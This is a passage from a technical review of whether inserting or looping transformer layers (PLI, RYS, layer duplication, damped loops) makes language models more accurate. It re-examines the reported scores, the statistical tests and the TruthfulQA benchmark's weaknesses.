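The p-values also depend on the statistical test, which the paper doesn't name. If the ± figures are standard deviations, an ordinary two-sample t-test gives about 0.02 for the unmodified model's MC1, close to the reported value. But it gives 0.23 for that model's MC2, compared with the reported 0.043, and 0.32 for ICD's MC2, compared with the reported 0.046. A paired test could produce the smaller values, but it only makes sense if the runs in each pair had something in common, such as a prompt.

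The MC1 scores of 43.13 and 43.90 in the main results aren't possible in a single run on all 817 questions. A run with 352 correct answers would score 43.08, and one with 353 would score 43.21. Similarly, 43.90 falls between the scores for 358 and 359 correct answers. The published scores could be averages over several runs, or some runs could have left out a few questions.

### How the default positions compare with others

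Chen and colleagues tried nine combinations of positions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using TruthfulQA itself. The unmodified model's MC1 is 43.13.

| Layers inserted after | MC1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 28 (default) | 43.90 | +0.77 |
| 12, 24, 28 | 43.42 | +0.29 |
| 12, 16 | 43.13 | 0 |
| 24 | 42.89 | −0.24 |
| 12, 16, 28 | 42.76 | −0.37 |
| 12 | 42.60 | −0.53 |
| 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 42.47 | −0.66 |
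| 12, 16, 24, 28 | 42.31 | −0.82 |
| 4, 12, 16, 24, 28 | 41.80 | −1.33 |

Only two of the nine combinations beat the unmodified model, and the average over all nine is 42.81, slightly below the unmodified model's score. The default combination scores highest, and picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the gain. If the combinations differed only by chance, with the spread shown in the table, the expected best score would still be about 43.7.

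Some of the differences may not be due to chance. The three combinations with four or five new layers scored lowest, which fits the earlier argument that each insertion gives later layers less familiar input. Only two of the four combinations with two or three new layers raised MC1, and a single layer added after layer 24 lowered it, although Chen and colleagues conclude that two or three layers work best and that one has too little effect.

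The default also raised MC1 on Mistral and Llama-2, so the gain is less likely to come entirely from choosing the positions on Llama-3. A cleaner test would be to choose the positions using half of the questions and report the score on the other half.

### Two formulas for the same layer

Besides Slerp, Chen and colleagues tried linear interpolation and what they describe as a smoother method based on a quadratic Bézier curve. A Bézier curve bends towards a control point $h$:

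$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)^2 w_l + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)h + \alpha^2 w_{l+1}.$$

They set $h$ to the midpoint of the two layers, $(w_l + w_{l+1})/2$. Substituting this gives

$$\begin{aligned} w_{\text{new}} &= \left[(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)\right]w_l + \left[\alpha(1-\alpha) + \alpha^2\right]w_{l+1} \\ &= (1-\alpha)\,w_l + \alpha\,w_{l+1}, \end{aligned}$$

which is linear interpolation. A curve can't bend towards a control point that already lies on the straight line between its ends.

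The two methods should therefore produce the same model and the same score. The table shows the reported MC1 scores, all obtained in combination with ICD.

| Interpolation | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| ICD alone | 61.76 | 45.09 |
| Slerp | 63.35 | 46.69 |
| Linear | 64.37 | 46.81 |
| Bézier | 63.10 | 47.42 |

Linear and Bézier interpolation differ by 1.27 points on Llama-3, or about ten questions, and by 0.61 points in the opposite direction on Llama-2. The two formulas compute the same weights, and although rounding can cause small differences, these seem unlikely to change ten answers. Something else probably changed between the experiments, perhaps whatever varied between the five runs.

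This accidental control shows roughly how much two tests of the same model can differ. The difference of 1.27 points is larger than PLI's gain on any of the three unmodified models, and not much smaller than its gain of 1.59 on top of ICD. It is also too large for the scores to show which interpolation is best. Linear interpolation had a higher MC1 than Slerp on both models, so there is no sign that preserving the length of the weight vectors matters, although this was the main reason for using Slerp.

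### Time and memory

PLI adds little running time. With two extra layers, the average time per example rose from 0.042 to 0.047 seconds on TruthfulQA, from 0.114 to 0.124 on StrategyQA and from 0.032 to 0.034 on GSM8K. These increases of 6% to 12% are in line with having 6% more layers. ICD more than doubles the time because it runs two models.

The memory figures are harder to explain. One new 16-bit layer has 218.1 million weights at two bytes each, so it needs 436 million bytes, or 416 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes).

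| New layers | Memory needed for weights | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 416 MiB | 287 MiB |
| 2 | 832 MiB | 343 MiB |
| 3 | 1,248 MiB | 530 MiB |

The reported memory increases are too small and also uneven. The second layer appears to add only 56 MiB, although all the layers are the same size. Storing the new layers at 8 bits per weight wouldn't explain the figures either, since three layers would then need 624 MiB. The unmodified model's total of 17,143 MiB is plausible for 16-bit weights. So either the measurements missed some of the memory, or the tested models did not contain complete new layers with their own weights. The true memory increase would still be modest, at about 5% for two layers.

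### Evidence on how PLI works

Chen and colleagues present three kinds of evidence that the inserted layers improve the model's handling of facts. The first concerns the hidden states after the last two layers. They summarised each set of hidden states as a normal distribution, with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, and measured how different the two distributions were using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two normal distributions in one dimension, this is

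$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2} - \frac12.$$

| Model | Version | MC1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | unmodified | 37.00 | 153.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | layers added after 24, 28 | 37.62 | 178.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | layers added after 4, 8 | 35.41 | 123.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | unmodified | 55.26 | 132,096 |
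| Mistral-7B-Instruct | layers added after 24, 28 | 56.00 | 174,080 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | layers added after 4, 8 | 54.32 | 122,856 |

The divergence rose when PLI helped and fell when it did harm. Chen and colleagues interpret a higher divergence as a sign that the final layer is better at producing factual words. But the formula depends only on the averages and spread of the hidden states, so an update towards a false answer could raise it just as much. Its scale also varies between models, with Mistral's value 860 times that of Llama-2. The comparison covers only two insertion schemes on two models, so the pattern may just reflect whether the model was disturbed early or late. The control with random updates described earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

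The second kind of evidence comes from read-outs. At the original layer 26, which comes after the first insertion, MC1 fell from 24.63 to 23.89 on Llama-3 and from 25.00 to 24.75 on Mistral, while MC2 and MC3 rose slightly. At the original layer 30, which comes after both insertions, MC1 rose from 26.83 to 27.94 on Llama-3 and from 25.36 to 25.85 on Mistral. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that PLI improves the intermediate layers. But all these scores are close to guessing, which would give about 20% with one correct answer and four or five false ones. Read-outs that capture so little of the model's ability to recognise true answers can't show much about whether an extra layer improved that ability.

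#### Three corrected answers

The third kind of evidence is three StrategyQA questions on which PLI changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer from a wrong "no" to a correct "yes".

The best example of the factual correction PLI is meant to produce comes from a question about whether a clouded leopard would encounter an awake pangolin. The unmodified model placed pangolins only in Africa and ruled out a meeting. With PLI, it correctly placed them in Asia too, where clouded leopards live.

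Another question is whether an art dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 with a Leonardo da Vinci painting. With PLI, the model estimated that the aircraft would cost about $80 million and that the painting would probably be worth less. Its final answer was that the dealer could afford the aircraft, which doesn't follow.

The last question is whether the name of Phobos, a moon of Mars, has a similar origin to that of the Roman god Pavor. The expected answer is "yes", since both names mean fear. With PLI, the model corrected its answer to "yes" but added a new hallucination, that the two words come from the same root. This is almost certainly false. Standard etymologies trace Greek *phobos* to a root meaning "to run" or "to flee", and Latin *pavor* to a different one. Also, at the start of inherited words, Greek *ph-* normally corresponds to Latin *f-*, not *p-*.

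StrategyQA scores only the final answer, so all three examples count as improvements. But PLI lowered this model's accuracy on the whole benchmark by 0.26 points, or about six of the 2,288 questions that Chen and colleagues used. If the three examples come from the same experiment, PLI must also have turned at least nine correct answers into wrong ones.

### Weaknesses of TruthfulQA

The strongest results for PLI come from TruthfulQA, but Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that simple test-taking strategies can identify many of the benchmark's correct answers. For example, if two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct one, and the option that differs most from the rest is often right. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Turner's post about the work, reports a theoretical accuracy of 79.6% for a simple decision tree, even with the question hidden.

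These strategies work only when a model is given all the options together. MC1, MC2 and MC3 scoring never does this, so PLI can't have benefited from the strategies directly.

The benchmark's makers responded with a version that pairs each correct answer with one false answer of similar length and format. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that nearly all models scored higher on this version than on the old one. If models had been exploiting the extra options in the old version, the strongest ones should have scored higher on the old one. The makers therefore think past results are probably valid.

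The new version has shortcuts too, and some could affect PLI. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the count of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

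This kind of shortcut can matter even when a model scores answers separately. If a change to the layer stack made "No" a more probable opening for any answer, it would, on balance, favour true answers without improving the recall of any fact. Namjoo and colleagues note that negation is partly legitimate here, because the right response to a question about a misconception is often "no". But a slight shift in wording preferences could produce a gain as small as six questions. This would be easy to check by comparing the openings of the answers that PLI corrected with the openings of those it made wrong.

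Other patterns are harder to remove. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on half of the revised benchmark with the questions hidden. The model then chose the correct answer 83% of the time on the other half. PLI involves no training, so it can't learn these patterns in the same way, but the result shows how well a model can score on TruthfulQA without using the question.

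Namjoo and colleagues also released a subset of 476 question pairs on which their six features are almost useless. Fourteen models rank in nearly the same order on this subset as on the full set, so surface features probably don't determine which models score higher overall. But the gaps between those models can be much larger than PLI's gains, and the smaller subset is less able to detect an improvement of under one point.

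A more basic limitation is that TruthfulQA measures more than knowledge. Its makers say that scores also depend on a model's "truthful orientation", its tendency to state the truth instead of a popular falsehood. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to strengthen this tendency considerably. A higher MC1 score could therefore mean that PLI helped a model recall more facts, or that it made the model slightly less inclined to repeat myths it already knew to be false.

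Free-form questions about ordinary facts would better show whether PLI makes a model more accurate or only more cautious. *HalluLens* (2025) includes a test that generates 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia each time and counts refusals separately from wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to answer 83% of the questions and was wrong on 48% of those it attempted. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 declined only 8% and was wrong on 81% of the rest. The test's size would also make small effects easier to detect.

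Independent tests of PLI would be especially useful because the published figures contain inconsistencies. Chen and colleagues promised to release their code once the paper was accepted, and the paper appeared at EMNLP in November 2025. But as of December 2026, there seemed to be no public code or independent replication.

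## Experiments that run existing layers more than once

Looping existing layers is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether extra depth helps a model trained without it. A loop runs the same layers again, so no blending can scramble their hidden units, whereas PLI's default layers only approximately repeat existing ones.

### Ng's repeated blocks

The idea for one of these experiments came from Goliath-120b, a model that a hobbyist built in 2023 by alternating blocks of layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-70B. In several places, the output of a later layer goes into an earlier one. The model works even though no layer received such input in training. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes a simpler version called RYS ("Repeat Your Self"), which runs a single model up to some layer, jumps back a few layers and then continues to the end. The layers in between run twice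 at full strength.

Qwen2-72B has 80 layers, which gives 3,240 possible blocks to repeat. Ng compared them on two quick probes. One consisted of 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247, which the model had to answer without any working. It earned partial credit for an answer with most of the digits right. The other used scenarios from EQ-Bench, in which the model predicts how strongly a person would feel various emotions. The best block was layers 45 to 51. (Ng numbers layers from zero, as do the other researchers who report layer numbers in this section.)

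Ng then repeated this block in a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B, and in 2024 the resulting model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The post gives the improvements as percentages, which must be relative changes, because if they were percentage points, the average score would have risen by 4.9 instead of the 2.61 in the post. The last column converts them to percentage points.

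| Benchmark | Score with repeated block | Relative change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
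| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

Ng had not used any of these benchmarks to choose the block, so the average gain is not simply a result of picking the block that happened to score best on them. But the largest gains were in mathematics and multi-step reasoning. The score on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, changed by about 0.15 points, well within the standard error of half a point.

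#### The scan of Qwen3.5-27B

In a second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng searched a newer 64-layer model much more thoroughly, testing single blocks, single layers repeated up to eight times, and 3,024 combinations of several blocks. Ng then trained a small predictive model on the measured results and used it to rank two million further candidates. The whole search relied on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotional scenarios.

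Picking the best of thousands of candidates on so few questions exaggerates the gain, so Ng retested 397 of the leading candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios. Four of them offered the best trade-off between size and score. Gains are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Arithmetic gain | Emotion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
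| 30–34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

The best single block in the original search was layers 24 to 34, with a combined gain of 0.210. It is missing from this list, so its combined gain on the larger sets was at most 0.129, the gain for layers 26 to 33. That is at least 39% lower than in the search. The small emotion probe could also miss real gains. In the search, repeating a single layer never raised the emotion score by more than 0.013, but running layer 33 twice raised it by 0.095 on the larger set.

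Ng concludes that layers 30 to 34 form a circuit that performs a complete reasoning operation. However, repeating layer 33 alone gave 94% of the largest gain on the emotion test, which is hard to reconcile with a circuit that has to run as a whole. The test asks for ratings from 0 to 100, so repeating a layer might also raise the score by shifting the numbers the model tends to give.

Ng's explanation of why the model still works when its middle layers are repeated is more persuasive. Ng ran a sentence about photosynthesis and a line of verse about the moon through the model, each in English and Chinese. From about layer 10 to layer 50, the hidden states of a sentence and its translation were more alike than those of two different sentences in the same language. If the middle layers share a common format, an earlier layer may still be able to use a later layer's output. However, four sentences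 are little evidence, and Ng subtracted the average of their hidden states at each layer, which forces some pairs to look opposed.

Neither post includes a test of factual recall. Arithmetic and emotional ratings require little stored knowledge, and the large validation sets test the same two skills as the small ones. RYS therefore provides some evidence that extra depth can help with a task the model wasn't trained for, but almost none that it reduces hallucinations.

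### Copies of the earliest layers

Smaller models show a rather different pattern. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) duplicated one self-attention layer at a time in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They tested every layer with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 duplications on ten tasks from BigBench, a large collection of language tests. A single duplication of a layer in the first tenth of the stack raised scores by an average of 8.8%. Duplicating middle layers gave mixed results, and duplicating later ones mostly lowered scores. In brief tests of larger models, duplicating the first layer raised scores by an average of 8.4% on Pythia-6.9B and 6.8% on Llama-3.1-8B.

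These are relative gains. A model whose accuracy rises from 25% to 27.2% has improved by 8.8%, but it answers only about two more questions per hundred correctly. Several of the tasks are also small, with 39 questions in Logical Sequence, 50 in Common Morpheme and 86 in Odd One Out. On Common Morpheme, duplicating the first layer of Pythia-160M raised accuracy from 0.38 to 0.44, which is three more correct answers.

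Eyal and colleagues report inconsistent figures for Odd One Out. In one place, they report that duplicating Pythia-160M's first layer once improved performance by 7%. In another, they report a rise from 0.25 to 0.34, which is a relative gain of 36%.

The researchers also measured how attention changed in Odd One Out, a task where the model has to spot the word that doesn't belong. After the duplication, attention from the other words to that word decreased. This could explain the improvement, but they measured it only on questions that the duplicated model got right and the original got wrong. A fair test would also include questions that the original got right and the duplicated model got wrong.

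Eyal and colleagues, like Ng, did not test whether a model recalls more facts. Their ten tasks cover topics such as logic, cause and effect, and analogy. They also trained a small added module and an answer layer for two question-answering datasets, but each question in those datasets comes with a paragraph that contains the answer.

### Damped loops on 45 pairs of models and benchmarks

Lizhang Chen and colleagues report the largest set of results obtained without training. Their method, a damped loop, scales down each repeated update. They ran it on seven families of models, usually over about four layers near the middle of the stack. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by 0.3 points or less, and six got worse by more than 0.3 points. The table gives some of the reported scores.

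| Model | Benchmark | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 57.14 | 59.79 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GPQA | 33.71 | 35.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 31.64 | 32.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | CommonsenseQA | 78.71 | 79.85 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | TruthfulQA, MC1 | 34.15 | 34.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GPQA, hardest subset | 36.36 | 34.85 |

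The gain on MMLU-Pro for Qwen3-4B-Instruct is almost six times the standard error of a single score, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. Some of the other gains are very small. On TruthfulQA, the model went from 279 correct answers to 283. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained nine answers out of 448.

#### Was there tuning?

Chen and colleagues say repeatedly that they used one recipe with "no per-cell hyperparameter tuning", where a cell is one model on one benchmark, but other parts of the paper contradict this. The main results are described as the best loop configuration per model family, and an appendix lists the best configuration found for each cell. The settings differ even within a model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the looped layers are 12 to 15 on MMLU-Pro, 16 to 19 on MMLU and 20 to 23 on OpenBookQA. According to another appendix, the 45 results came from "a structured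 per-cell search" that covered about 720 cell-configuration pairs, or 16 configurations per cell.

Choosing the best of many configurations can make noise look like progress. If 16 configurations had no real effect and their scores varied independently, the best would score on average 1.8 standard deviations above the unmodified model. The true bias is probably smaller, because similar loops tend to give similar scores and the researchers screened their candidates on a set of 16 tasks and on MMLU. Still, the 27 gains and six losses don't show what a user would get by applying one fixed recipe. Chen and colleagues also count any improvement above 0.3 points as a gain, although they say scores on small benchmarks can vary by up to 0.5 points between runs.

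The screening caught some loops that only appeared to help. Looping layers 8 to 11 of Qwen3-0.6B-Base raised the average on the 16 tasks by 1.33 points but lowered MMLU by 1.21. Looping layers 7 to 10 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a similar effect.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the researchers say they fixed the looped layers in advance, so this is the cleanest part of the study. All eight accuracy scores in the main table rose, by 0.19 to 1.14 points. But the researchers ran 19 tasks, and a longer table in the appendix shows only those on which at least one of two loop methods helped. The appendix table includes a 1.51-point fall on the hardest part of GPQA, which the main table omits.

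#### Knowledge or calculation?

The loop may have improved reasoning rather than the recall of facts, although Chen and colleagues call it a "knowledge refiner" because its gains were largest on multiple-choice exams that demand knowledge. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 5.9 points in college physics and 5.6 in high-school mathematics, but its average over all 57 subjects fell by 0.11. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained six points on "global facts", which has only 100 questions, and more than five each in high-school physics and mathematics. These subjects depend at least as much on working something out as on recalling it. The model also wrote out its reasoning on MMLU-Pro, so better reasoning could have raised its score there.

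That result depended heavily on what the model stored in its key–value cache. As a model writes, this cache keeps a summary of each token at every layer so that later tokens can attend to it. A loop changes the hidden state, so the researchers had to choose which version to store. With the same added depth in each case, storing the summary computed from the state before the loop gave the gain of 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, using the state after the loop gave a gain of 1.00, and storing nothing for the looped layers lowered the score by 8.86 points.

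### Equal parameters and equal compute

Even a reliable gain over the original model leaves open whether the loop was a good use of the extra computation. In October 2026, Sukthanker and Cameron, researchers at Microsoft, proposed two tests to settle this. If a loop runs $m$ of a model's $N$ layers a second time, each token costs

$$c = \frac{N+m}{N}$$

times as much. Most of their loops have a $c$ of 1.25, so every token costs a quarter more for as long as anyone uses the model.

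The equal-parameter test compares the looped model $L$ with a twin $U$, which has the same weights at the start and the same training but no loop. The equal-compute test compares $L$ with the best result $e$ that an unlooped model can achieve for the same cost or less, for example by writing longer answers:

$$\Delta_{\text{param}} = \mathrm{Acc}(L) - \mathrm{Acc}(U), \qquad \Delta_{\text{FLOP}} = \mathrm{Acc}(L) - \max_{\mathrm{cost}(e)\,\le\,\mathrm{cost}(L)} \mathrm{Acc}(e).$$

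A loop is worth having only if both differences are positive. When the loop involves no training, as with PLI, the twin is the unmodified model.

Sukthanker and Cameron applied the equal-parameter test to a damped loop in the finished model Qwen3-8B and to loops that Qwen3.5 models learned during fine-tuning. If a row covers several benchmarks, the score is the average across them.

| Model | Training with the loop | Benchmarks | Twin | Looped | p-value |
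|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | GSM8K | 89.4 | 91.4 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | MATH-500 | 76.0 | 76.6 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | short | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 44.2 | 48.3 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | short | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | short | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | long | five benchmarks | 59.7 | 59.7 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | long | five benchmarks | 67.6 | 66.3 | 0.16 |

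Only the smallest model clearly benefited. The researchers also tried a more elaborate method on the 4B model, which rewarded it for making good use of the second pass and penalised it for drifting from its original predictions. This method lowered the average score from 60.3 to 51.0 when applied after the model had learned to reason.

The lack of a gain at 4B isn't because the tests were too easy. On the five benchmarks, the 9B model scored 7.9 points higher than the 4B model and had about 2.25 times as many parameters. The long-trained loop multiplies the cost per token by 1.29. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation, this much extra computation should be worth about 2.5 points:

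$$7.9 \cdot \frac{\ln 1.29}{\ln 2.25} \approx 2.5.$$

The 95% confidence interval for the loop's actual effect was −1.1 to +1.1 points, which excludes a gain of that size. Sukthanker and Cameron acknowledge that the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows that the experiment was sensitive enough to be informative, unlike tests of PLI on 817 questions.

#### Unfinished answers

Part of the 0.8B model's gain came from a reduction in a common problem with small reasoning models, which often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. A simple rule called budget forcing also reduces this problem by cutting the reasoning short so that the model has room to answer, and it requires no extra computation per token. It raised the unlooped model from 44% to 54%, above the 48% that the looped model reached without the rule.

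When both models used budget forcing, the looped model still scored higher in the equal-compute test, 57.3% to 54.8%. With three times as much fine-tuning for both, it led 64.1% to 60.2%. So the loop helps the smallest model in some way besides getting it to finish its answers, although the researchers don't know why this doesn't happen at 4B. Someone with more memory available would do far better with an unlooped 4B model, which scored 83% after the short fine-tuning.

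#### Cheaper ways to improve a finished model

The result for Qwen3-8B without training is more encouraging than the p-value of 0.06 alone suggests, because in a wider search Sukthanker and Cameron found a loop that significantly improved scores on both GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. They scored MMLU-Pro from the model's first choice of letter, without written reasoning, so the MMLU-Pro gain can't come from better written reasoning. It is some of the best evidence that extra depth can improve answers directly. But this loop made the model about 1.8 times slower, and similar searches on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B gave small changes that were mostly not significant.

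Damping made these loops usable. When Sukthanker and Cameron ran the same seven middle layers of Qwen3-8B twice without damping, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 76.3% to 54.0%. Performance dropped more sharply when Chen and colleagues ran four middle layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model four times without damping. The model's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from about 13 to 1,054.

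Ng's blocks raised scores even though they ran at full strength. One likely reason is that they were a smaller share of the model, since seven layers make up 9% of Qwen2-72B but 19% of Qwen3-8B. Another is that Ng chose the blocks from thousands of candidates. PLI also applies its added update at full strength, but it spreads only two new layers over a stack of 32, which makes it closer to the Qwen2-72B case.

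On mathematics, using a larger model or voting over several answers looks better than looping. The unmodified Qwen3-14B generates text faster than the slow looped 8B model and beat it on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, though not on GSM8K. Taking a majority vote over several answers from the 8B model added four to five points on MATH-500, while looping added less than one point and took 1.7 times the original running time. Looping a finished model therefore makes sense mainly when memory is limited and slower generation is acceptable.

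### Lower perplexity without better answers

Sukthanker and Cameron wanted to choose which layers to loop without looking at benchmark answers. They found that picking the loop with the lowest perplexity on held-out text often selects loops that merely make the model less confident.

Take a model that has to choose between two tokens. It gives its favourite a probability of 0.98, but the favourite is right only 80% of the time. Its perplexity is

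$$e^{-(0.8\ln 0.98 + 0.2\ln 0.02)} \approx 2.22.$$

If the model's confidence falls to 0.80, its perplexity drops to 1.65, but its accuracy stays the same because none of its top predictions change.

Something similar happened in Qwen3-1.7B. The loop with the best ordinary perplexity reduced it by 17.1%. Raising the softmax temperature of the unmodified model, a setting that flattens its probabilities, reduced it by 27.4% with no loop at all. To remove this effect, Sukthanker and Cameron gave each version its own best temperature $T$:

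$$\mathrm{PPL}_T = \exp\Bigl(\min_{T>0}\,\mathrm{loss}(T)\Bigr).$$

On this measure, the loop was 12.2% worse than the unmodified model. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was worse too, at 59.2% compared with 68.2%.

Loops that lower the corrected perplexity don't reliably improve accuracy either. The researchers found such loops at every model size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, but the loops clearly improved accuracy only at 8 billion, with a slight improvement at 32 billion.

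The DoLa results showed that MC2 has the same weakness, so anyone who reports that an added layer improves MC2 scores should also report the unmodified model's score at its best temperature.

### A different route for each question

All the loops so far repeat the same layers for every question. CoLa (chain of layers), as Sukthanker and Cameron describe it, instead decides for each input which layers of a frozen model to skip or repeat. A question about a common fact might need only some of the layers, while a harder one might need some of the middle layers to run twice.

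What such a search proves depends on whether it can see the right answers. Let $c(q,r)$ be 1 if route $r$ gives the right answer to question $q$, and 0 otherwise. A search that checks each attempt against the answer key, and keeps any route that works, achieves an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\max_r\,c(q,r)$$

on $n$ questions. No method that has to choose a route before seeing the answer can do better with the same set of routes, so this is an upper bound.

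The bound can be very loose. If every route led to a random choice among four options, a search over ten independent routes would find a correct answer to $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94%, of the questions, even if the model stored none of the facts. Real routes are neither random nor independent, but any change that makes a model's answers vary gives such a search more chances to succeed. A correct answer from one of the routes is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact and only needed the right layers to retrieve it. A fairer control would sample as many answers from the unmodified model as the search has routes, and count a question as solved if any of them is right.

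A useful system has to pick the route from the question alone, which requires a learned router. PoLar, a later method by the same researchers, aims to learn these programs of layers. Sukthanker and Cameron conclude that methods in this group can improve on the model they start from, but that nobody has compared them with an identically trained twin or with other ways of using the same amount of computation.

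The evidence is more encouraging for models that receive substantial further training with loops. The same review cites TaH2, which trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 3.4 to 16 billion tokens. At equal computation, using a fixed number of loops did worse than not looping, but adapting the number to the input helped. Choosing when to loop may therefore matter more than looping itself. However, these results are for reasoning models after billions of tokens of training, so they provide little evidence about factual recall in a model that hasn't been retrained.

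### Where each method works best

If extra depth helps by giving the model more time to recall a fact, the position where it helps most might show where recall happens. The table shows the positions each group preferred, with PLI's included for comparison. Depth runs from 0% at the input to 100% at the output.

| Method | Model | Best position | Depth | Part of the stack | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
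| Eyal and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 1B | one layer near the input | 0–10% | early | ten BigBench tasks |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3.5-9B | layers 0–7 of 32 | 0–25% | early | corrected perplexity |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3.5-4B | layers 1–8 of 32 | 3–28% | early | corrected perplexity |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3-8B | layers 13–19 of 36 | 36–56% | middle | corrected perplexity |
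| Lizhang Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | layers 15–18 of 36 | 42–53% | middle | mostly multiple-choice tests |
| RYS | Qwen3.5-27B | layers 26–33 of 64 | 41–53% | middle | arithmetic and emotion ratings |
| RYS | Qwen2-72B | layers 45–51 of 80 | 56–65% | middle to upper | arithmetic and emotion ratings |
| PLI | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | after layers 24 and 28 of 32 | 75% and 88% | upper | TruthfulQA |

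The middle layers are the most common choice for repeating. In seven of the nine models that Lizhang Chen and colleagues compared, the best loop was centred 45% to 60% of the way up. Sukthanker and Cameron found nearly the same position in Qwen3 without using benchmark answers. In Qwen3-8B, loops that began in the first seven layers ruined the model. But in the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5, the best loops by corrected perplexity were right at the start, and loops that began at layers 13 to 20 made perplexity worse. In Ng's scan of the 27B version of Qwen3.5, loops in the middle did best. These results rule out a simple rule about depth, though they don't directly contradict each other, because the models differ in size and the researchers used different criteria.

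The best position is also often only slightly better than many others. Lizhang Chen and colleagues tried a four-layer loop at 16 positions in Qwen3-4B-Base. Thirteen of these positions, ranging from 19% to 83% of the way up the stack of layers, raised the average score on the 16 tasks they tested. When Sukthanker and Cameron trained Qwen3-8B with its loop, the position their search had found was no longer clearly better than others on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro.

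These results neither support nor refute the idea of a single "fact layer", because the layers that are useful to repeat need not be the ones where the model recalls facts. For example, if layer 20 adds "Olympia" to the hidden state whenever the question is about the capital of Washington State, running it again would mostly add the same thing. If the first run was enough, the answer wouldn't change, and a search for useful loops would miss the layer that supplied the fact. If the layer wrongly added "Seattle", a second run would strengthen the error.

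Running a layer more than once can help even if it stores no relevant facts, perhaps by gathering more information from the question or by making the model less likely to repeat itself. The layers must also be able to process their own output, which seems to be easier in the middle of many models, whatever those layers do. PLI's preference for the upper layers is therefore compatible with facts forming early, late or gradually across the layers.

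## Comparison with retrieval and fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues offer PLI as an alternative to retrieval and fine-tuning, but they compare it only with other methods that intervene while the model is running. None of these methods gives the model documents to consult or trains it to be more factual, so the results can't show whether PLI does better or worse than retrieval or fine-tuning. The three approaches also correct different errors.

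| Cause of the error | Changing layers or decoding | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never stored the fact | no | yes, if the search finds it | yes, with enough varied text about the fact |
| It stored the fact but didn't recall it | possibly | yes | possibly |
| It recalled the fact but gave another answer | possibly | often | possibly |
| It guessed when it should have declined | only as a side effect | partly | yes |

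Retrieval addresses both of the first two causes by putting the fact in the prompt, so nobody has to find out which one applies. This is most useful for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models store rare facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeds 25 points.

### ICD: contrasting a model with a copy that hallucinates

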